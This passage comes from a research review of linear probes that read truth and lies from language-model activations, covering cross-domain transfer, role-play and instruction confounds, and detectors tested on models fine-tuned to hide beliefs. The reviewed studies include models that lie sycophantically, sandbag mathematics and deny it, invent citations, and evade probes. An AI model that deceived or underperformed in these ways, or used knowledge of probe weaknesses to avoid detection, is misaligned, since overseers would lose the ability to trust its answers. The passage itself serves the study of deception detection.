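| HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

The ARC direction worked better on MMLU biology than a direction fitted to MMLU biology. The fitted direction gained 7.7 points in Gemma and nothing in Qwen. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to having only 10 to 30 examples for each MMLU subject, some of them ambiguous. Noise from these examples would also lower the cosine between the two directions, so a low cosine is poor evidence that the model represents science and biology answers differently.

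The correct answer in HellaSwag is the most natural ending to a passage, not a true one, so there is little reason to expect a truth direction to work on it. Directions fitted to HellaSwag also did worse than the model's probabilities in Gemma and Llama. TruthfulQA gives clearer evidence that transfer is limited, because directions fitted to it gained about 38 to 45 points in these models. Some of its correct answers are refusals such as "I have no comment", so these directions may track caution as well as truth.

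Armstrong and colleagues also used the ARC direction to choose among five answers that a model had written to each TriviaQA question. Its choices were 35.3% accurate, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 46.7%. They blame the length and form of the written answers. The failure also fits the idea that a model's own mistakes look different from wrong answers supplied by someone else, but the experiment changed both the form of the answers and who wrote them. Using short answers in the same format, some supplied and some written by the model, would separate the two explanations.

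### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that both sides are partly right. On this view, a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work in a single domain to ones that work in all. The experiments covered five kinds of truth:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
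| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information. |

For each of the first four kinds, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write about 1,200 statements, half of them false. They made the false ones in several ways, such as adding "not", changing a number or substituting a wrong name. Each of the 4,000 ethical examples contains a description of an action and a judgment about whether it is wrong. The main experiments used logistic regression on activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over all the tokens of the statement or reply.

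A probe trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The probes also worked on most of three existing tests of deception, which involve insider trading, deliberate underperformance and lying in a role. But they scored only about 0.55, close to guessing, on two new datasets.

The first dataset concerns sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model a multiple-choice science question and recorded its answer. They then asked again after a user claimed to be an expert and named an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. For comparison, they kept the question and the user's biography the same but had the user name the model's original answer.

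Some of these switches may be changes of belief rather than lies, because an expert's opinion is evidence and the model switched more often when it had been less confident. The researchers tried to exclude such cases by keeping only questions on which the model had been confident, or only those it had first answered correctly. Both filters gave similar results, but neither fully rules out a change of belief.

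The second dataset, of "expectation-inverted" lying, puts true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. A false statement then follows the user's instruction, so the researchers counted true statements as the lies. With these labels, a probe for literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, and a probe for following the instruction should be near 1. A score of 0.55 fits neither, so the instruction must have disrupted the readings. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it had learned something related to literal truth but usually scored false statements higher than true ones.

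Training a model to be an assistant may be part of the reason these probes do poorly on sycophantic lying. Probes for factual, logical and other ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B without this training, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistant versions. The two Qwen models showed the same difference only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily. The paper suggests that this change in the geometry of the models' representations may explain why assistants are more sycophantic, but the comparison doesn't show which caused the other.

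### Comparing probes by their scores

The ordinary cosine treats all directions in activation space alike, although activations hardly vary along most of them. In these experiments, nearly all the variation lay along fewer than 200 directions out of 8,192. Two probes may have very different weights along the remaining directions and still give similar scores. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* therefore weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activations vary in each direction:

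cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

The weighted cosine of two probes is the correlation between the scores they give to the test statements. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers that vary independently, with variances of 9 and 1, and the probes are w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0, but their weighted cosine is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, because both scores depend mostly on the first number.

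Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. For Azizian and colleagues' probes, the ordinary cosine accounted for only 35%. A small ordinary cosine is therefore poor evidence that two probes read different information. The transfer failures Azizian and colleagues found do not depend on which cosine is used.

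The 98% figure is also less surprising than it looks. The probe trained on the target dataset sorts that dataset almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must sort the dataset well too. The weighted cosine is useful for explaining past results but not for predicting whether a probe will work on a new subject, because calculating it requires a probe trained on that subject. Anyone with the labels to train one could use them to test the old probe instead.

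### What training on everything can show

A single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well in each domain as the best specialised probe, including on the two kinds of lying. The researchers conclude that general directions exist even where transfer between pairs of domains fails.

In the formula d_i = g + s_i, if each specific part s_i is three times as long as the general part g, the directions for any two datasets have a cosine of only 1/10. A probe trained on one dataset will then transfer poorly to the other, even though g works on both. A model can therefore have a general truth direction even when probes fail to transfer between pairs of subjects. The failure may only mean that training on one subject can't isolate that direction, just as training on affirmative statements can't separate t_G from t_P.

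But a joint probe can succeed even if there is no shared part. Suppose g is zero and the specific parts are perpendicular and equally long. A mass-mean probe trained on n domains points along their average. It still separates true from false statements in each of those domains, but the gap is 1/√n times as large as a specialised probe's. With seven domains, a gap of five standard deviations shrinks to 1.9, which gives an AUROC of about 0.91 if the scores follow bell curves. The same probe would perform at chance on an eighth domain.

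A direction found only by training on every domain is therefore little evidence that a probe will work on a new one. Someone who wants to detect a new kind of lie has no examples of it to train on. The paper acknowledges that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

The informative test is to leave one domain out of the training data and then test the probe on it. The joint probe did well on the three older tests of deception, which don't appear in the paper's list of its training data. This suggests some transfer to new material, but most of the specialised probes had already done well on those tests. A harder test would be to train a probe on everything except sycophantic lying and then test it on sycophantic lying. Results were mixed when ordinary question-answering tasks were left out of training. Liu and colleagues found about 70% accuracy on the omitted tasks,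 while Azizian and colleagues found large losses.

#### Removing directions one at a time

The researchers also tried to separate general directions from specific ones by erasing them. They trained a probe on all the domains, took its direction v, scaled to length 1, and removed it from every activation:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

They then trained another probe on what was left and repeated the process, so that each new direction was perpendicular to the earlier ones. The first five directions all worked across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. After also removing directions shared by smaller groups of domains, they trained a probe for each domain on the remainder. Most of these probes were accurate in their own domain and near chance elsewhere.

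This shows that the activations contain truth-related information specific to one domain. The evidence for general directions is weaker, because they come from training on several domains together, and a direction learned that way could be a sum of domain-specific ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers erased everything that a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth, such as fictional truth, and retrained the probes for the other kinds. The retrained probes remained accurate in their own domains and still transferred to some other domains, but failed completely on others. A mathematical model fitted to these results gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains, which is evidence against both a single universal direction and a fully separate direction for each domain.

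The general direction also did worse than domain-specific ones in a test of whether the model uses them. In Llama-8B, the researchers shifted activations along each direction and measured how much the model preferred a correct answer to a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, which may favour directions fitted to facts. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that the truth direction that works across the most subjects is the one that guides the model's answers.

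### Do models arrange their truth directions alike?

Truth directions also differ within ordinary factual knowledge. Vicidomini took the direction along which true and false versions of a sentence differ most in Qwen2.5-1.5B and measured how well it classifies statements. The table compares the direction's AUROC with that of logistic regression.

| Statements | Direction of largest difference | Logistic regression |
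|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact, a varied set of facts | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

Vicidomini attributes the large gap on the mixture to one direction having to work for many kinds of fact, while logistic regression can combine directions. But a weighted sum of directions is itself a direction, so logistic regression also scores every statement with a single vector w. The table therefore shows that one direction can work fairly well on the mixture, though it is not the direction of largest difference.

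In 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters, he then fitted a separate direction to each of 33 relations in CounterFact, such as a person's mother tongue, a product's manufacturer or a place's continent. For each model, he calculated the cosine between every pair of directions, 528 in all, and then correlated these cosines between models. A positive correlation means that pairs of relations with similar directions in one model tend to have similar directions in another.

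Limited data make each model's cosines noisy, which lowers the correlations. Vicidomini corrected for this by dividing by the highest correlation that the noise would allow:

corrected agreement = observed correlation / √(r_A·r_B)

Here r_A and r_B measure how well each model's results repeat when he samples different facts. If they are 0.80 and 0.90, the highest possible correlation is about 0.85, so he would correct an observed correlation of 0.68 to 0.80. He left out relations whose true and false statements a model barely separated. The results agreed to some extent for all 91 pairs of models, with an average corrected correlation of 0.798. The pattern was absent from the embeddings, so the models' layers must have produced it.

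Such agreement would be unlikely if the differences between truth directions were random fitting errors. But it doesn't show that a probe for one relation works on another. Before comparing models, Vicidomini reversed some of the directions so that they agreed with one another as well as possible, regardless of which end meant "true". Two relations can therefore have similar directions in his analysis even if a probe trained on one would give reversed readings on the other. In an earlier analysis of eight relations, the direction for continents pointed the opposite way from those for languages, although the signs sometimes changed when he resampled the facts. All 33 relations concern stored facts, so his results don't show where a direction for arithmetic would lie.

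### Fictional and unfamiliar statements

A new subject may include names that rarely or never appeared in the model's training data. How a probe reads statements about them depends partly on which statements were labelled "not true" when the probe was trained. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, studied this with statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some were fictional, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." They tested 21 models on statements about cities, medicines and word definitions.

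They first trained a linear probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabelled one group of fictional or invented statements as true, trained a new probe, and tested both probes on the same held-out true statements. Their main measure was the retraction rate:

retraction rate = true statements that only the first probe accepts / true statements that the first probe accepts

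If the first probe accepts 300 true statements and the second rejects 60 of them, the retraction rate is 0.2. The model's activations are identical in both cases, so a retraction reflects a change in the probe's boundary rather than in the model. Relabelling invented statements generally caused more retractions than relabelling fictional ones. Dies and colleagues interpret this as a link between stability and familiarity, since the models' training data probably mentioned Bikini Bottom but not Norminsk.

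The experiment's design could also explain the probe results. The two groups of invented statements differed mainly in the spelling patterns of their made-up names. When the researchers relabelled one group as true, the other stayed "not true", so the new probe had to separate the two. Relabelling the fictional statements set an easier task, because both invented groups kept the label "not true". The boundary may have moved further for invented statements because their labels were harder to fit. Relabelling both invented groups together would test this.

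A second version of the experiment avoids that problem by using no probe. Dies and colleagues put 100 fictional or invented statements into a prompt and asked the model whether a real statement was correct. Invented statements again tended to disrupt the answers more than fictional ones, and the models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. The effect may have come simply from filling the prompt with meaningless sentences. The control prompts contained true statements from other subjects, so they don't isolate the effect of meaninglessness.

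## Can a probe give stable readings without tracking belief?

A probe can give "Lima is in Peru" the same reading in several wordings and languages, reverse that reading under negation, and still track something other than what the model believes. It might respond to words that appear with true statements in its training set, to how likely the text is, to whether an answer follows instructions, or to what some other person or group believes. A probe that tracks one of these will give the expected readings under some changes but not others, so researchers can choose a test to expose the one they suspect.

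| What the probe might track | What its readings can survive | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Words that go with truth in the training set | Rewordings that keep those words | Translation, or statements with a different vocabulary |
| How likely the text is | Most paraphrases and translations, many changes of topic | Negation, or a prompt that makes the false answer likely |
| Whether an answer follows instructions | Any change to a plain statement with no instruction attached | An instruction that the true answer breaks |
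| What a character in the prompt believes | Paraphrase, translation, negation and joining with "and" or "or" | True and false answers compared under the same character |
| Common opinion | The same changes, if the opinion is consistent, and changes of topic | A statement on which the model's belief is known to differ from common opinion |

### Cues in the wording

Garg measured the wording floor of the standard test sets with classifiers that received the words, word pairs and short strings of characters in each statement. The floor was 0.46 on `cities`, about the same as guessing, but 0.99 on `larger_than` and 0.97 on `smaller_than`. In `larger_than`, a sentence containing "than ninety" is usually false, and a classifier that learns a weight for each number in each position can compare any two of them. A probe that scores 0.99 on `larger_than` after training on it therefore does no better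 than a classifier that uses only the wording. The same score on `cities` can't come from these wording cues.

To test transfer, Garg trained the classifier on the same sets as the probe and applied it unchanged to the new set. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with that of the mass-mean probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on two LLaMA-2 models.

| Training sets | Test set | Wording floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
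|---|---|---|---|---|
| `larger_than`, `smaller_than` | `sp_en_trans` | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| `cities`, `neg_cities` | `neg_sp_en_trans` | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| `cities` | `neg_cities` | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| `larger_than` | `smaller_than` | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The top two rows support the probes. Nothing in the wording of number comparisons helps to classify Spanish translations, yet the probes were almost always right. Garg expresses this as the share of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy that a probe closes:

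(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

The bottom two rows are harder to interpret because every cue in `larger_than` reverses in `smaller_than`, so cues learned from the training set give wrong answers on the test set. This explains the floor of 0.00. The 13B probe's 0.07 could come from the same cues or from a feature for "the first number is larger", since either would reverse the probe's readings.

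The floor of 0.35 for `neg_cities` has a different cause. That set repeats every city and country in `cities` with "not" inserted and the label flipped, so a classifier that has memorised "Lima" with "Peru" as true gets the negated sentence wrong. A linear classifier, which memorised less, scored 0.47. The 70B probe's 0.37 is close to the floor, but a probe can reverse on negated statements without memorising pairs. Vicidomini found an even stronger reversal on facts absent from the probe's training data. Removing the training cities from `neg_cities` would show how much memorising contributes to the reversal.

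These floors are also minimum estimates, because a better classifier might extract more from the same words.

### How likely the text is

A probe can score above the wording floor and still track how likely a sentence is. Garg's classifiers learned only from the training statements, whereas a language model has learned which sentences are common from a huge amount of text. People write "Paris is in France" far more often than "Paris is in Japan", so likely sentences about familiar facts are usually true.

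The positive correlations between truth and likelihood that Marks and Tegmark measured turn negative in the negated sets, at −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. Their probes for likely text fell below chance on sets of this kind, but the truth probes in the second row of the table above scored 0.96 and 0.99 on negated translations, which likelihood alone can't explain.

Shifting a model's activations along the probe's direction is a less reliable way to rule out that the probe tracks likelihood. The mass-mean direction for likely text scored 0.70 in the 13B model and 0.68 in the 70B model, where 1 means that the model labelled false translations "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. The truth direction fitted to `cities` scored 0.77 and 0.58. The likelihood direction was therefore about as effective as the truth direction, even though it classifies statements badly and the truth direction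 classifies them well. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the translations. Repeating the experiment on negated translations would test this, because a likelihood direction should then push the model's answers the wrong way.

A probe could pass negation tests by tracking likelihood and reversing its reading whenever a statement contains "not". *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) changes how likely an answer is without negating anything. The prompt contains a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, most of them answered wrongly, the model gets a new question, such as whether 11 is prime. The false answer was more likely in every case, with a typical probability of about 0.999, compared with about 0.012 for the true answer.

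A truth probe trained on plain affirmative and negated statements still ranked the true answers higher in Llama 3.3 70B (AUROC 0.98) and Gemma 3 27B (0.96). In Gemma 4 31B, the AUROC was only 0.59. The same training data can therefore produce a probe that is robust to likelihood in one model but not in another.

### What a character believes

A language model can write as a flat-earther as easily as it can write as a helpful assistant. Suppose a probe tracks the beliefs of whichever character the prompt describes. If the prompt describes a flat-earther, the probe gives a high reading to "The Earth is flat" and to every paraphrase and translation of it, and a low reading to "The Earth is not flat". A flat-earther's views can be as coherent as anyone's, so tests of coherence would not show that the probe tracks the character's beliefs rather than the model's.

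Burns and colleagues based CCS on the premise that few features of a language model other than truth are consistent under negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) disputes this, arguing that other people's beliefs are consistent in the same way and that representing many of them is useful to a language model. In its experiments, existing label-free methods produced probes whose readings matched a simulated character's opinion, although the paper accepts that these probes may have detected something other than the character's belief.

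*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests how far playing a character changes a probe's readings on plain statements. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B take on 15 historical characters and compared statements the character would have believed with statements the character would have rejected, all of them false today. For Darwin, one believed falsehood was "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which refers to a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. A probe that tracked only truth should treat both kinds of statement alike.

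When a model was made to answer in character, whether through a prompt, example answers or fine-tuning, the probe's readings were higher for falsehoods that the character would have believed. But the effect was small compared with the gap between true and false statements. Fine-tuning the model on answers written in character raised the readings for these falsehoods by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

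More intensive character training, which also teaches the model a written account of the character's worldview, raised the readings by 0.12. The model then defended the character's false beliefs against a challenge 62% of the time, up from 14% with the simpler fine-tuning. Training that makes a model broadly malicious raised the readings on falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and that model defended false claims 56% of the time. The two models defended false claims about equally often, but their readings rose by very different amounts. Either the character-trained model was still playing a role, or the probe did not detect all of the change in the model. Sturgeon and colleagues add that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

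### Probes tested on answers given in character

The statements in that experiment came from the researchers, and the model might never have made them itself. Von Klinski and colleagues instead used answers that models wrote themselves. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B 1,486 yes–no questions each, once under an ordinary assistant prompt and once under a prompt that assigned a character, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." This gave 8,916 answers, half true and half false. The 15 characters included believers in pseudoscience, people from fictional worlds and holders of outdated theories.

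They applied eight existing probes for truth, lying or deception, one of them in two versions. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. Every false answer therefore came after a character prompt and every true one after the assistant prompt, so a probe could score well by telling the prompts apart. To remove this cue, they also placed both the true and the false answers after the character prompt.

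Three further tests, one of them the quiz, each set truth against a single rival:

- In the likelihood test, the prompt makes the false answer the likely one.
- In the character-belief test, a character called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her.
- In the instruction test, the prompt demands a certain format, and only the wrong answer uses it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model appears to reply "(13)" or "[11]".

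The table shows AUROCs in Llama 3.3 70B for some of the probes, including a new one that von Klinski and colleagues trained. An AUROC near 0 means the readings follow the rival instead of the truth.

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Character prompt for both | Likelihood | Character's belief | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
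| The same, read at the end of the turn | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.923 | 0.465 | 0.164 |
| The same statements as replies in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| The model's replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Chat replies plus forced-opposite questions (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

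The plain-statement probe scored only 0.607 on answers given in character, but the character was just part of the reason. When both answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt, the probe still reached only 0.766. Much of the failure came from reading the activation at the last token of the answer. Reading it at the marker that ends the model's turn raised the score under the character prompt to 0.898.

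Other probes did depend on the prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers followed the character prompt, but scored 0.991 when both followed the assistant prompt. Attaching an answer to a prompt that hadn't produced it can't by itself explain the drop, because the assistant-prompt version did that too.

A score far below 0.5 under the character prompt suggests that the readings follow the character, but the false answer is also more likely there and suits the prompt better. The separate tests help distinguish these explanations. In Gemma 4, the chat-reply probe scored 0.215 under the character prompt. It passed the likelihood and character-belief tests almost perfectly but scored 0.044 on the instruction test, so instruction-following is the most likely explanation. The "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests in Gemma 4 but still scored only 0.171 under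 the character prompt, so it must respond to something the tests don't cover.

The character-belief results vary widely between models. The chat-reply probe scored 0.791 in Llama, 0.000 in Gemma 3 and 1.000 in Gemma 4. With only 200 short answers in the test, a modest shift in the same direction on every pair could move a score from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so one model's result is weak evidence about truth probes in general.

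In Llama, existing probes had the most consistent trouble with the instruction-following test, where all but one scored below 0.5. The exception ranked answers backwards on other tests. The instruction-following test may be harsher than it looks, because "(13)" gives the right number even though it is a wrong reply to someone who asked for square brackets. A probe that gives it a low reading may be tracking whether a reply is acceptable, which is broader than truth. Acceptability and truth could coincide on a plain statement with no instruction attached, and paraphrasing or translating the statement would not show which one the probe tracks.

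### What different training data changed

The new probe was trained on the same kinds of statement as the chat-reply probe, plus questions that came with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, one prompt tells the model always to answer "No" and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. Von Klinski and colleagues supplied both possible answers and labelled "Yes" as true. In these examples, the true answer goes against the instruction, and the models gave the obedient answer more than 99% of the probability.

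*The Truth Was Never Gone* explains that if the true answer and the answer the task calls for agree throughout the training data, the two sets of labels are identical, so the data can't show which one a probe has learned. Training on cases where the two answers differ can show this.

The added questions raised the score on the instruction test from 0.105 to 1.000 and the score under the character prompt from 0.885 to 0.976. The perfect score is unsurprising, because the training data targeted that weakness. The improvement under the character prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters. A version trained only on cities and translations did equally well, so the improvement didn't depend on the extra subject of chemical symbols.

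Fictional characters remained the hardest case for the new probe. For a wizard from the world of Harry Potter, its AUROC in Gemma 3 was only 0.693 when both answers followed the character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models were trained on so much text about these fictional worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real one.

### Common opinion

Even the new probe could be tracking what informed people generally believe. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as the answer it consistently gives as an ordinary assistant, and they discarded every question on which that answer was wrong. On the remaining questions, the model's belief, the truth and expert opinion are the same. The experiment can therefore distinguish the assistant's view from a flat-earther's, but not from expert opinion. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge a similar limit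 in their own work, which used only simple, uncontroversial statements.

The historical falsehoods are weak evidence that past opinion affects readings. After Llama was fine-tuned to take on a character, the falsehoods that the character would have believed had an average reading of 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before. Their average before fine-tuning was therefore about 0.38, already well above the average for false statements. This could be because the probe partly tracks what people have believed, or because the model is less sure about the aether than about whether Baghdad is in China.

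A clearer test needs a belief that the model holds and almost nobody else does. One way to create such a belief is to fine-tune a model on a false fact. *Believe It or Not* (2025) did this, and also supplied false facts in a prompt, measuring both kinds with truth probes. Telling the model that it had been trained on false facts, to encourage it to scrutinise its beliefs, lowered the readings more for the prompted facts than for the fine-tuned ones. This is roughly what we would expect if the readings followed how firmly the model held each claim. Public opinion about the real world was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference, although fine-tuning might also change what the model represents as public opinion.

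Question format can make this kind of test misleading. When the false facts appeared as answers to multiple-choice questions, the probes gave them high readings both in the model implanted with those facts and in the original model. Without the comparison to the original model, the readings would have looked like evidence of a deeply implanted belief.

### Models trained to hide a belief

Researchers can also try to separate what a model believes from what it or anyone else says by studying models that hide a belief. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) point out that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

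Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some assume the user is a woman, or a man, but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. Others deliberately do badly at mathematics in English, or invent citations on AI safety, and deny doing so. Each model writes out its reasoning before it replies, and the researchers kept only cases where the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

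They tested three detectors that don't read this reasoning. The contrast probe is trained on true facts that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The "Did you lie?" probe reads the model's activation at the point where it answers that question. The third detector uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all three did better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. The table compares results on these prompted lies with results on lies by the specially trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies classified as honest.

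| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop came from the cut-off. Cooney and colleagues had set it on ordinary conversations, and it did not suit these models. The contrast probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC of 0.75 shows that it still ranked many lies correctly.

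The cause of the drop also differs between detectors. When a prompt asked the original models to hide the user's gender, the contrast probe and the unrelated questions already did badly, so the kind of lie was enough to make them fail. The "Did you lie?" probe still reached 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later failure. Probes for ordinary truths had a similar problem with new kinds of lie, such as sycophantic and expectation-inverted ones.

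#### What the results mean for plain statements

None of these detectors is a truth probe in the usual sense. The contrast probe is trained only on true statements, and its two classes differ only in the instruction that precedes them. Its failure shows that it learned something narrower than lying, but is only weak evidence about a direction fitted to true and false statements. Whether a reply is a lie also depends on both its content and the model's belief about it. A truth probe could read the belief correctly and still be useless as a lie detector if researchers applied it at the wrong token or chose a bad cut-off.

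In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern without probes. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether they had lied, and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Unreliable labels may partly explain this, since about a quarter of them changed when another model reviewed them. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that pressure or role-play might change what a model believes, in which case some of the supposed lies were sincere.

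The models that Cooney and colleagues trained were meant to avoid this doubt, but the researchers acknowledge a weakness in their check on belief. To prove that a model believes something it denies, they must already have a way to detect the lie. They used the model's written reasoning, so the test contains only beliefs that appear in it. A fourth detector, a separate language model that read the reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected the cases in the same way.

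This selection could make the probes look either better or worse than they are. Beliefs that a model spells out may be easier to find in its activations than beliefs it never writes down, so the probes might do even worse on the unwritten ones. But the models were trained on examples of such reasoning and may have learned to reproduce it without holding the belief. In that case the labels would be wrong, and a probe that gave the supposed belief a low reading would be right.

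Cooney and colleagues reduced this second worry by testing some of the models on unfamiliar tasks. For example, they asked the models to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, where the past participle shows whether the speaker is a man or a woman. On tasks like this, the models acted on their trained assumption about gender 60% of the time in one version of Qwen and 78% in the other. The models trained to do badly at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems. Cooney and colleagues did not test the other seven of the 13 models this way.

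These models would also allow a direct test of truth probes. Researchers could fit a probe to ordinary true and false statements, then apply it unchanged to "The user is a woman", "The user is not a woman" and a French translation. They would run this test on models trained to assume the user is a woman and on models trained to assume the user is a man. Neither likelihood nor common opinion would explain a difference in readings between the two groups. If the readings matched the assumed gender in each group and were consistent across the three sentences, the probe would very probably be tracking something the model itself had learned to represent as true.

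## How should a probe be tested for stability, and what does a failure mean?

Results about truth probes often conflict because researchers make different choices before running a test, such as which facts to include and which layer to probe. In a careful procedure, researchers make these choices in a fixed order. They also measure the probe's readings on individual facts, because these can change a lot even when the score for the whole dataset does not.

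### Choose facts the model knows

A probe that tracks belief should give a reading near 0.5 when the model has no belief, so facts that the model doesn't know can make a good probe look unstable. Vicidomini checked what Qwen2.5-1.5B knew by giving it the beginnings of 200 CounterFact statements and letting it generate up to eight more tokens. It produced the right answer for 64 (32%). The model may know more than that, since it can know an answer and still continue the sentence differently.

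Even repeated correct answers don't guarantee a firm belief. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as several speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. Some of this drop may be reasonable, because other people's agreement is evidence. But the model resisted better when it also knew related facts. Xu and colleagues wrote about eight related questions for each fact and calculated

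score = share correct on the main question × geometric mean of the shares correct on the related questions

If the model always answers the main question correctly and gets four related questions right 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, the score is 0.77. When other speakers gave misleading answers, accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points for the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8 points for the 35% with the lowest.

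If the stability test includes French, the knowledge check should too, since the model may know a fact only in English. Researchers can keep the facts that fail the check as a comparison group. A good probe should give less confident readings on these facts.

Negation tests also need statements that are either true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* includes sentences with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model has no evidence for this sentence or its negation, so low probe readings on both could be correct.

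### Write each fact in several forms and check the meaning

A stability test needs several wordings of each fact, including at least one translation and at least one negation. Inserting "not" into a sentence doesn't always negate it. "Some cities in Peru are on the coast" and "Some cities in Peru are not on the coast" are both true, so a perfect probe would give both a high reading. "Every city in Peru is not on the coast" is ambiguous, because it could mean that no city in Peru is on the coast or only that some aren't. Starting the sentence with "It is not the case that" removes the ambiguity but makes the wording less natural.

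Imel and Qi (2026) faced a related problem in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, which tests the probabilities that language models write in their answers. Some of their negations of real fact-checking claims also changed the tense or the degree of certainty, so they added 24 invented situations with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. "The token is red" and "The token is blue" are exact opposites here, and neither contains "not". The probabilities that three small models gave for such pairs still didn't add up to 1, so trouble with the word "not" can't be the whole explanation.

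Translation can change how a sentence expresses negation. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of negation in multilingual models, lists 49 cases across six models in which a negated Chinese example was ineligible for its analysis. In 44 of them, the sentence used a negative prefix or an antonym, as English can use "unsafe" or "dangerous" instead of "not safe". Such a sentence may be a good translation, but it doesn't test how a probe responds to a separate word for "not".

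Automatic paraphrasing involves a trade-off between keeping the meaning and changing the words. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had several models paraphrase questions from TruthfulQA and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether the paraphrases kept the meaning. Qwen2.5-3B's did so only 65% of the time. Qwen3-8B's did so 99% of the time but were often close copies of the original, so even a probe that relies on surface cues might pass a test that uses them. DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases were more varied and kept the meaning 96% of the time, though this figure comes from its own ratings.

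It is safer to have people compare the sentences without seeing the probe's readings. Researchers can check a translation by having someone who hasn't seen the original translate it back into English. Back-translation catches many errors but misses any that the second translator happens to reverse.

### Split by fact and choose the layer on training data

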